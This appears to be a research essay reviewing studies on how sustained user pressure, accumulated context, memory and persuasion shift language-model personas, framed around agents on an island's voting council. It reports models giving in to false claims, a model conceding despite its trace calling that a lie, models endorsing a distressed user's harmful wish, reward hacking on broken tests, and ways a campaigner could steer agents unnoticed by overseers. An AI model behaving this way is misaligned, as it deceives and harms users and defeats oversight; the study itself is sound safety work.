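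In the debate part of the test, the model had to defend an assigned side of a question. The simulated user disagreed four times, repeating the same sentence and giving no reasons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, had a Turn of Flip of 0.83 and reversed itself 2.63 times per conversation. The 72-billion-parameter version had a Turn of Flip of 4.90 and almost never reversed itself. GPT-4o scored 4.67, and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, scored 4.97.

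The same models did much worse when the user slipped a stereotype into a request for advice and then defended it with anecdotes and statistics. GPT-4o's score fell to 1.23, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 4.47 to 2.73. A proposal that takes a neighbour's hostility for granted is more like this test than an open debate about war.

SYCON-Bench also has a somewhat encouraging result for persona designers. When Hong and colleagues told models to reason as a third person called Andrew, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's debate score rose from 2.44 to 4.56. Playing a character can apparently help a weak model hold an assigned stance. But Andrew had no history or politics of his own, and the experimenters chose the stance.

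A model that changes its answer has not always adopted the user's view. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) tested 42 compact models that answer questions about images. About 36% of their initially correct answers changed before the questioner had suggested any false alternative. Such instability makes models unreliable voters, but a campaigner needs their answers to change in a particular direction.

Five turns are also too few to show how current models respond to a persistent user. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a confidently mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The simulated user adapted each message to the last reply, had to make a new argument every time and could never concede. The table shows how often four commercial models collapsed, meaning they asserted the user's claim as a general truth in their own voice.

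| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Each model failed to give the correct answer at the start on 2% to 8% of the false facts, so its apparent collapse on those was ignorance. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, and a human who labelled 100 of them agreed with it on 88. Neither problem is large enough to explain the rise between turn 5 and turn 25.

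Pressure was more effective when the user adapted it. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of the false facts within five turns when the user followed SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts, and on 50% with an adaptive user. Similarly, in human groups, dissenters who varied their answers according to a rule had more influence than those who repeated themselves.

Emotional appeals preceded a weaker reply 44% of the time, compared with 20% for fallacious logical arguments and 22% for plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's replies were already weakening.

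All four models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers explicitly train models not to endorse stereotypes but have no equivalent training for defending a fact against a stubborn user. If so, a campaigner would do better to try to change the council's factual beliefs than its values. The council's training would probably lead it to refuse a proposal like "We should seize the islet." But if it accepts the factual claim "Those boats have been carrying weapons since March," it may find the patrols reasonable without changing its values.

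Models can also act on a premise they decline to endorse. In one of the stereotype conversations, the model told a traveller that he did not need to believe everyone in a country was out to get him, but should act as if they were. The strict criterion did not count this as a collapse. A council could likewise approve patrols while still describing the neighbours as friends.

### Ordinary conversations and small steps

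Few people argue like the user in SPINE, whose conversations *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes as near-continuous cross-examination. *FIGS* introduces a gentler test with ten messages, half of them from a user who might mention a hard week, cite some experience or ask again. The paper also criticizes benchmarks such as SYCON-Bench for not distinguishing between giving in to pressure and changing one's mind for a good reason.

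The eight tested models were still sycophantic in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27%. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them.

Instructing agents to prioritise accuracy might help a council defend itself. With this in the standing instructions, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. Many models also became colder toward users who had shared something personal, which would be tolerable in an agent acting as defence minister, though a serious fault in a companion. No model ever failed to revise its position when the user supplied good evidence. But the evidence in the test scenarios was genuine, and an agent that couldn't independently check a user's documents would have more trouble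 with forged ones.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a gradual campaign of small requests, although it studies emotional attachment. A language model played one of four users: a student, a novelist, a lawyer or a widowed retiree. Each began with an ordinary request or small talk. In the escalating conditions, the user then increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, bonded with it, depended on it, or did all three. In a control condition, the same user did none of these things. The study tested eight models in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns, and a judge scored each reply from 0 (the model keeps a boundary) to 3 (it actively encourages the user).

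When the user escalated in all three ways at once, Gemini 3 Flash's acceptance of being a person rose by an average of 0.34 points per turn and typically reached a score of 2 by the fifth turn. GPT-5's scores stayed flat, and neither Claude model reached 2 on any of the combined measures. Singh and colleagues think that each reply that accepts the user's framing becomes the starting point for the next request. The scores fit this explanation for only some of the models.

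The sizes of these effects are uncertain. A second judge ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but scored the most encouraging model 2.4 times as high as the least encouraging, compared with 7.1 times for the first judge. In 10 of the 24 main comparisons, the two judges also disagreed about whether the escalation had a significant effect. Models from the same provider resembled each other more than models of similar size from different providers did, so the choice of provider probably affects a council's resistance a good deal.

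### How examples accumulate in the context

Repeated messages can also influence a model without any argument or social pressure. Many-shot steering shifts a model's behaviour without retraining, by filling its context with many examples of the wanted behaviour. In 2024 Cem Anil and colleagues reported that the effect follows a regular curve, in which the first examples change little, further examples change behaviour quickly, and the effect eventually levels off.

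Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain this curve as Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in. During training, a language model learns to continue texts by many kinds of speaker. Each example in the context is then evidence about which of them is speaking now. If $o$ stands for the odds that the speaker is a particular persona, their formula is

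$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m.$$

Here $b$ is the logarithm of the odds before any examples, $N$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly additional examples lose their effect. The last term describes activation steering, a direct change to the model's internal activations. Users can only write to the model and cannot change its activations directly, so for them $m = 0$.

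In the simplest case, $\alpha = 0$ and every message doubles the odds that an agent will speak as a conqueror. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, the probability is about 3% after five messages. Ten messages multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the probability to about 50%, and after fifteen it is about 97%.

The measured curve rises more slowly because later examples add less than earlier ones. The third column of the table uses $\alpha = 0.5$, chosen only for illustration, which makes the evidence grow with the square root of the number of messages. The first message doubles the odds in both columns.

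| Messages | Every message doubles the odds | Later messages add less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 97% | 1.4% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 95% |

In general, the two possibilities become equally likely after

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

examples. The starting odds therefore have a large effect. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an agent that began at 1 to 10 would reach the even point after 11 messages instead of about 100. A persona with a warlike reputation might begin with such odds, though nobody has measured them for Sun Tzu.

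Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say certain things. The personas included several that developers train models to avoid, such as a narcissistic one. On data they had set aside, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and the formula also located the even point accurately. They found comparable evidence in two other small models. They leave open whether the much larger models of 2026 follow the same curve.

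In the slower column, the agent still speaks peacefully seven times out of eight after 50 messages, half the number needed to shift it. Someone overseeing a council who reads a few transcripts a month could easily conclude that nothing was happening.

A user's proposals may carry less weight than the examples in these experiments. The experimenters filled the context with complete exchanges, including answers in the persona's voice, whereas an e-resident normally writes only the user's half and the agent writes the other half. The agent's own earlier concessions would then be the strongest evidence in the context. This connects the mechanism to sycophancy, because an agent that gives in a little to be agreeable adds an example of giving in to the context.

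In the theory, an answer that doesn't fit the persona counts as evidence against it. If the ordinary residents' 120 monthly proposals in the earlier example favoured restraint with equal force, they would offset 120 of the campaigners' 300, leaving about 180 as net evidence for the conqueror. Other residents can therefore protect the council by writing proposals, as long as those proposals take a position on the same matter.

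### Stated beliefs and actions after a long context

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such shifts extend to what an agent does. They asked a model for its position on a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and asked again. Before and after the task, they also had it choose an action, such as selecting a software tool, that implied a position on the same question.

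In some of the tasks, another model tried to change the tested model's position or action over ten rounds, either in a debate or with a fixed persuasion technique. The topics were moral dilemmas and requests that some models refuse as unsafe. The table gives the share of cases in which the position or action changed. The figures for stated beliefs and actions under persuasion are for the factual-information technique.

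| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: action | Persuasion: stated belief | Persuasion: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

Every model's actions changed, but these changes did not always match the changes in what it said. GPT-5's statements changed more often than its actions. Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its statements, so an overseer who read only its statements would have underestimated the change. In both models, stated beliefs shifted within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

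Claude often refused the unsafe requests and tended to persuade its partner that they might be harmful, so some of the movement in other models was probably toward caution. These figures therefore do not show that the models became less safe. Because the models are open to persuasion, a patient Gandhi persona could presumably influence a wavering colleague too.

Reading alone also changed the models' stated positions and actions. After reading political books and documents of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of survey questions and its actions on 23.3%. The stated positions generally moved toward the politics of the text. GPT-5 changed less, at 13.5% and 10.1%.

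Geng and colleagues then hid up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each survey question, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. The test covered only six texts and ten questions, but the result suggests that a text's general framing causes much of the shift. If so, a council that reads hundreds of proposals about threats and encroachment could move toward aggression even if none of them argues for it.

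### How long instructions keep their force

A council's main defence against all this is its persona instructions. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well such instructions last. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to reply only in French or to be joyful at all times. At each round, they inserted a question that revealed whether the chatbot was still following its instruction.

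In 200 conversations, Llama-2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less and gradually adopted its partner's, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 similarly followed its own instruction less and less.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that the drift comes from the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that weights earlier text when it produces the next word. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the weight on the instructions stayed roughly constant within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next, which coincided with the drift. Boosting the attention to the instructions, or repeating them before each message, reduced the drift but made the model perform somewhat worse.

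Both models are now several generations old. The large models in SYCON-Bench already held an assigned side for nearly all of five turns. In FIGS, an instruction to prioritise accuracy still strongly affected 2026 models after several rounds of pressure. Current models therefore follow a clear rule well over a short conversation. Neither test lasts as long as a campaign would, and "be accurate" is a simpler instruction than "be Marcus Aurelius". SPINE's 25-turn conversations are longer, but its models had only a minimal instruction with no persona and no advice on handling disagreement, so their collapse rates are weak evidence of how a well-instructed agent would do.

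### Agreeing with a user and adopting the user's goal

An agent that tells an insistent user "you're right, we should expand" may not pursue expansion when that user is absent. Some models write out a reasoning trace before they reply, and Tang and colleagues examined the traces from the point where models gave in to the user. The trace still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of claim. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in at turn 12, although in its trace it had called agreeing a lie and planned a correction, which it then left out of the reply.

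A concession of this kind is a reason to doubt that the model's disposition has changed, but the software still counts the vote, whatever the trace contains. It would help to have each agent debate with the user's messages in view, then vote in a fresh context that holds only the persona instructions and a neutral summary. This would remove the pressure and any accumulated examples before the vote. The summary would have to be neutral, which is hard to guarantee when an agent under pressure writes it.

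Memory can undo this protection. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested agents in five-turn chats where a user pressed a claim. They then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new session, so an agent could carry the claim over only by writing it into its notes. In one case, a user insisted that throwing things away is never right and promoted a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as a preference. When later asked to write a decluttering guide for a client, it told the client to catalogue every item under that method.

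Across 16 models and two agent programs, agents relied on the user's claim in later answers in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% where they had not. The second figure is high because the questions often returned to the same situation, and agents could take the user's side without memory of the user. Agents might also save the more plausible claims, which would exaggerate the effect of saving. But the gap was still 28 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task.

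Some details of these experiments resemble the gradual campaign closely:

- In 38.8% of runs, agents recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning an opinion into a fact or a standing procedure. In 25% of runs, the note no longer mentioned where the claim came from.
- Agents seldom saved passing opinions. One of the programs did so in 7% of runs, but it saved 77% of claims that users presented as a procedure for future tasks.
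- Saved claims spread to other subjects. When the later questions concerned a different field, answers relied on the claim in 43.4% of runs with a saved note and 17.8% without.

Newer models fail less often. With the same agent program, the overall failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Among the latest models from four developers, a saved claim still raised the rate from 16.8% to 40.8%. Two other benchmarks show that memory can have the same effect as an insistent user. In *PersistBench* (2026), models repeated extreme views from stored notes when answering neutral questions, with nobody pressing them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this "memory-induced sycophancy" and describes agents that follow a user's old views over current evidence.

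Under the stricter test for a hostile disposition, the change in these agents carried over to new sessions and even new subjects, but it was in their notes. The claims concerned topics such as household clutter and social dilemmas, and relying on a claim falls short of pursuing a goal. For example, an agent that had stored "the neighbours are arming" might recommend patrols whenever someone asked about the coast, but never raise the subject itself.

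Mao and colleagues also tried several remedies after the first chat on one model, MiniMax-M3. With no correction, later answers in the same field relied on the claim in 36.3% of runs. When the user took the claim back in conversation, the rate fell to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete its note lowered the rate to 30.3%, even though about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified worked best, lowering the rate to 27.8%.

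A council could apply that instruction to what its agents remember of private chats, but hardly to its own constitution, since agents are supposed to treat that as binding. On Sensay Island, every successful proposal becomes part of the constitution.

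## Persona drift measured inside the model

The experiments so far judge a model by what it writes and does. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also read its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They can use these numbers to track how far the model has moved from its usual character during a conversation.

Each list of activations marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a personality trait can correspond to a direction in that space. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues called such directions persona vectors. Chen's team told a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and compared the activations, as Beckmann and Butlin explain in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). The team mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding the evil vector to the activations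 brought out malicious behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that behaviour. The vectors were not independent, and training a model further on a narrow task could shift several of them together.

### How the Assistant Axis works

A persona vector tracks one trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looks for a direction that distinguishes whole characters. The "Assistant" is the helpful persona that companies train their models to have. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the later stages of training select this persona from the many characters a model can already simulate, and refine it.

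Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in these steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and prepared five different instructions for playing each.
2. The model answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work.
3. A second model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers dropped those that were not. They separated answers that fully adopted the role from those that still mentioned being an AI.
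4. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a point for each role.
5. They applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the next most important direction, and so on.

In all three models, the leading direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The ordinary Assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as

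$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}},$$

where $\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the fully adopted roles. A reply with activations $h$ has the position $\langle h, v\rangle$ on this axis, and a higher value means a more Assistant-like reply.

They recommend this definition because the leading component may not separate the Assistant from other characters in every model. That component can also depend on which roles researchers choose. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) used roles that differed in social scale, and its leading component ran from small-scale to large-scale roles instead.

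To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues used activation steering to push the models along it. When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its real name, but when pushed away from the Assistant it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing models toward the Assistant made them less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with an instruction to play an extremist or criminal.

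Sensay's Churchill spoke of itself as an AI without the "human spark", which resembles the answers that only partly adopt a role. It may therefore be closer to the Assistant persona than one would expect from its name, but nobody has published its activations.

### Which conversations cause drift

In the conversation study, Lu and colleagues gave the models no persona and had another model play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, and repeated the study with three models as the user. The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed close to the Assistant persona. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

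The model's replies tended to be far from the Assistant persona after users pressed it to reflect on its own nature, disclosed emotional distress or asked for a particular authorial voice. Its replies stayed close to that persona when users asked technical questions, requested edits or set clearly limited tasks.

None of the four domains resembles a campaign for conquest. But asking the Churchill agent for a rousing speech about the fishing grounds would probably move it further from the Assistant than asking it to compare the costs of two patrol boats, because the speech is similar to a request for an authorial voice, while the comparison is a limited task.

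A move away from the Assistant isn't necessarily a move toward hostility. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues had models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then asked a second question that invited a harmful answer. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The first answer's position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often harmful answers followed. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

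The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Gandhi and Genghis Khan personas could also be equally far from it. An overseer who monitored only this distance could not tell them apart, and might flag a Gandhi agent that was playing its part well.

### The latest message and the conversation before it

The most important result for gradual steering is that a user's latest message predicts the model's position well but predicts the change in that position poorly. Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used each embedding to predict the position of the model's next reply and how much that position had changed since its previous reply. The $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) was 0.53 to 0.77 for the position and 0.10 for the change.

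Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends most strongly on the latest message, rather than on its previous position. If so, fifty messages of groundwork might achieve little more than one well-chosen message, and an ordinary resident's next question might undo their effect. Timing would matter more than persistence, so a campaigner would especially want to supply the last text an agent reads before voting.

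The low figure for change is not very surprising, because the change depends on the model's previous position as well as on the message. Suppose that a question about the model's inner life always puts it at −10 and a request for a checklist always puts it at +10, so that the message completely determines the position. A question about its inner life then produces a drop of 20 if it follows a checklist request, but no change if it follows another question about its inner life.

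Because the messages behind the high figure came from all four domains, the embeddings could predict much of the variation just by separating coding from therapy. That would not show how much the latest message matters compared with earlier ones on the same subject. The latest message also left 23% to 47% of the variation unexplained, and the conversation history could account for some of that.

In Lu and colleagues' case studies, the models drifted slowly. One simulated user became increasingly convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept objecting, and Qwen's position moved away from the Assistant. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another conversation, Llama gradually presented itself as having a special relationship with a distressed user and finally endorsed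 their wish to leave the world behind.

Both results can be true because users read the replies before they write again. If Qwen's reply moves slightly toward the user's view, the user can push further in the next message. A model could therefore drift steadily even if its position depended only on the latest message.

In the table's invented example, a user sends ten messages that push the agent away from its starting position of 0, with strengths $m_t$ rising from 1 to 10. Then someone sends a neutral message with strength 0. In the middle column, the latest message alone sets the position, so $p_t=-m_t$. In the last column, the agent keeps 80% of its previous position, so $p_t=0.8p_{t-1}-0.2m_t$.

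| | Latest message alone | Most of the position carries over |
|---|---|---|
| After the first message | −1 | −0.2 |
| After the fifth | −5 | −2.3 |
| After the tenth | −10 | −6.4 |
| After the neutral message | 0 | −5.1 |

An overseer would see a gradual slide in both cases. Only the neutral message reveals how much the agent has carried over.

One of the case studies suggests that real models fall somewhere in between. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position immediately dropped. Ordinary requests for explanations raised it again, but Qwen needed several to return to the Assistant's range. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns, though it had consistently given unethical information earlier. The instruction to play the broker was still in its context and could still influence its replies.

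### The same question after different histories

A better way to isolate the effect of history is to keep the last message fixed and vary what came before it. Ding, Yu and colleagues did this in *ContextEcho* (2026). They copied the context of real coding sessions at different points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of similar length. After the filler, one model said it had no preferences, but after a real session it chose Python. A judge scored how Assistant-like the answers were from 0 to 3. For 17 of 23 models, the average score across the tested parts of the session was at least 0.3 lower than after the filler.

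History therefore affected the answer even when the latest message was identical. But in a separate analysis of 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect. The kind of text in the context seemed to matter more than the order or number of events.

These results come from coding, where Lu and colleagues found little drift. But Lu and colleagues tracked activations while the model helped with code, whereas Ding and colleagues scored its answers to personal questions afterwards. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the analysis of 57 sessions, even the direction of the average shift depended on which model judged the answers.

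In a September 2026 extension to newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01, so an operator could not assume that a new model would be stable. But expressing a preference for Python is very different from endorsing an invasion, so these figures do not show which models users could most easily make aggressive.

The results suggest that a large amount of belligerent text might shift a council agent early, and that adding more would have little further effect. This differs from many-shot steering, where the effect can appear late. One possible reason is that coding sessions don't consist of repeated examples of the behaviour the test measures.

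### Limiting drift with activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with activation capping, a form of activation steering that intervenes only when the model leaves a chosen range. At each selected layer, they replace the activations according to

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

Here $v$ has length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $\tau = 5$. A reply at 8 doesn't change, because the smaller of $8 - 5$ and 0 is 0. The cap moves a reply at 3 toward the Assistant by 2, to 5. The cap therefore sets a minimum, rather than a maximum, on how Assistant-like the model can be.

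The best setting put the floor at about the Assistant's average position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful persona with a harmful request, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary for general readers, gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

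These prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time in the uncapped models, so about 26% to 35% would still work after a 60% reduction. But in the case studies, capping produced safer replies to the same user messages. Qwen still accepted the role of information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

Moving a model back along the axis does not always restore its behaviour. When Ding and colleagues tried this with Qwen 3 32B after a coding session, its position recovered but its answers became slightly less Assistant-like. They added a fixed push at one middle layer, whereas Lu and colleagues capped eight later layers at once, so the result doesn't refute capping. It does show that a model's position on the axis can look normal even when its behaviour has changed.

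### Could a council use it?

A council's agents should leave the Assistant persona, because the design depends on characters with different views. A floor at the Assistant's average would pull the Sun Tzu and Gandhi agents toward the same helpful consultant. They might keep their names and some of their manner, as Qwen's information broker did, but if their judgements became more similar, the 17 votes would be less independent.

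Agents can also drift back toward the Assistant without any intervention, as their persona instructions lose influence. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes replies that revert to the model's generic tendencies. That could make a Genghis Khan agent safer while weakening a Gandhi agent's commitment to non-violence.

*ANIMASK* (2026) found more stable characters in simulated stories. Characters given explicit persona instructions kept their knowledge, relationships and traits throughout, scoring 87 to 96 out of 100 on average. The analysis excluded characters whose persona was not clearly present at the start, which biases the results toward stability. Debate may make personas less stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that instructions to debate had this effect in groups of agents.

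An operator could instead set a separate floor for each persona, based on how it behaved before any campaign began. This would let the Sun Tzu persona stay in character while limiting further movement away from the Assistant. The persona could still become more warlike without moving further away.

Capping a specific trait would be more useful. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried this on the newer Qwen3.5-27B, targeting reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the intended task. On programming problems with deliberately broken tests, capping cut the rate of reward hacking from 27% to 3% or lower without a significant loss of ability. Written principles against cheating did just as well, with a rate of 2%, though Meek and colleagues expect them to weaken over long contexts.

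A council would need a similar direction for aggression, and examples of each persona accepting and rejecting force. The direction might not mean the same thing for every persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) derived a preference direction from the ordinary Assistant and found that it influenced all six personas tested, but on open-ended prompts it could make an evil persona more evil. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that a behaviour can act as an ordinary persona trait in one model and a safety-sensitive policy in another. An operator would therefore have to repeat the work after changing models.

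All these interventions require access to the model's activations, which companies renting a commercial model normally don't have. The evidence for the Assistant Axis comes from three open models, none of which was a frontier model or trained to reason before answering. No known study has measured the axis in a larger or more recent model.

A written reminder doesn't require such access. After the coding session, Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that told the model it was an AI assistant without personal preferences and demonstrated a brief answer. This restored Assistant-like answers in nearly all the models. In four Claude models, this recent exchange worked better than putting the same identity reminder in the standing instructions. A council's reminder could come just before the vote, but it would have to restore Gandhi's character rather than the Assistant's.

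## Experiments that make a persona more extreme

In September 2026, Seckin and colleagues published an experiment in which one language model played an ordinary American and another tried to make that character's beliefs more extreme. Activation caps and written reminders, by contrast, are meant to keep a persona as its designer intended. This experiment is closer to Thomson's worry than the experiments about traffic lights or household clutter, because two of its questions concern violence.

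### How the radicalization experiment worked

Seckin and colleagues wrote 3,309 personas from answers to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. One of them is Yolanda Cruz, a 34-year-old part-time secretary with three children who is slightly conservative, thinks you can't be too careful with people and is very happy these days. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, played both the persona (the target) and the influencer. The experiment had four steps:

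1. The influencer chats with the target until it can state, in five to ten words, a belief that the target holds.
2. The target names a related belief that follows from this one. From a list of ten trivial beliefs, such as that tea is more relaxing than coffee, it also picks the one that resonates with it least.
3. For 30 turns, the influencer either reinforces the belief the target already held, which the researchers call resonance, or promotes the trivial one, which they call persuasion.
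4. At the start and after every five turns, the target answers a questionnaire about the belief.

The target reports six things on the questionnaire: how important the belief is, how warmly it feels toward supporters and opponents, how much money it would give to the cause, how much time it would give, whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, and whether it would go to war to defend the belief. The answers stay out of the conversation, which would be impossible with people because they remember what a researcher has just asked them.

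Some influencers could use any method, while others had to use one of seven tactics, such as flattery, emotional support, criticism of opponents or unverified claims. All had instructions to hold an extreme position, rating the belief's supporters 100 out of 100 and its opponents 0, and giving 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month. In matched control conversations, the influencer kept a neutral tone, rated both sides 50 and gave no time or money.

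### Reinforcement worked better than persuasion

A target's answers might change during any long conversation, so the comparison has to remove whatever happened in the neutral ones. For each measure, Seckin and colleagues calculated a difference in differences:

$$\Delta = (R - R_{\text{control}}) - (P - P_{\text{control}}).$$

$R$ is the average score after reinforcement, $P$ is the average after persuasion, and the control terms are the averages after the matching neutral conversations. In an invented example, willingness to go to war is scored from 1 to 5. It averages 3.5 after reinforcement and 2.5 in the matching control, and it averages 2.0 after persuasion and 1.6 in the matching control. Reinforcement added 1.0 and persuasion added 0.4, so $\Delta$ is 0.6. A positive $\Delta$ means that reinforcement had the larger effect.

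Both methods made the targets' answers more extreme, and reinforcement consistently had the larger effect. Reinforcement also shifted the related belief, which the influencer was not trying to change. Most measures rose early in the conversation and then levelled off. The stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had followed the same pattern under persuasion.

No tactic worked best on every measure. Criticising opponents made targets commit the most time and become the most willing to use violence, but it seemed to have less effect on the gap between their warmth toward supporters and toward opponents. Much of that weakness came from confusion about who was on which side. In one conversation, the influencer concluded that its target believed people's jobs determine their intelligence or worth, when the target believed the opposite. By turn 20, the target rated people who held that belief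 at 0 and those who rejected it at 98. A campaigner who misjudged a Gandhi agent's beliefs could likewise strengthen its pacifism.

Whether persuasion works may depend more on the model than on the technique. Geng and colleagues tried five techniques, including appeals to shared values, empathy and the views of prominent people. Depending on the technique, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 61% to 73% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 15% to 29%.

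### What the comparison leaves out

The persuasion condition was an odd test because its influencers promoted opinions about tea and violets, which were unlikely to make a persona aggressive however strongly it came to hold them. None of the influencers had to argue for something the target firmly rejected, as a user would when trying to persuade a Gandhi agent to support conquest. The result therefore shows that a belief an agent already holds is easier to make more extreme than a trivial one, but not that an opposing belief protects the agent.

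Geng and colleagues tried to persuade models out of a position they had just taken, but the models had no persona to maintain. The researchers also did not try reinforcing the original position for comparison.

The control conversations may also make the other influencers look more effective than they were, because a neutral influencer that doesn't care about the issue could have lowered the target's answers. The extreme influencers' instructions included amounts of money and time in the same units as the questionnaire, so a target whose partner mentions $10,000 a month may simply answer with a larger number. This second objection applies less to the questions about protest and war, because the influencers' instructions gave no position on either.

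Motivated reasoning, people's tendency to defend conclusions they already favour, is one possible explanation for the advantage of reinforcement. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on models without personas and did not find the human pattern. Seckin and colleagues' targets did have personas, so this result doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, but there is a simpler explanation.

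In the Bayesian account of accumulated examples, how much a message visibly changes an agent depends on the agent's starting odds. A message that doubles the odds of endorsing force raises one agent's chance from one in three to one in two, but raises another's only from 0.1% to 0.2%, a change no questionnaire would detect. The same message would then seem to have a strong effect on the first persona and none on the second. Nobody has tested this explanation on the radicalization data.

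### How far to trust the answers

Seckin and colleagues asked each target the same questions nine times before the conversation began, and the answers varied only modestly, so the initial answers were not random. They also repeated the main conditions on two other open models and again found that reinforcement had the larger effect. One of them, Qwen3-8B, is about the same size as the original model, so the replication is weak evidence about the much larger models of late 2026.

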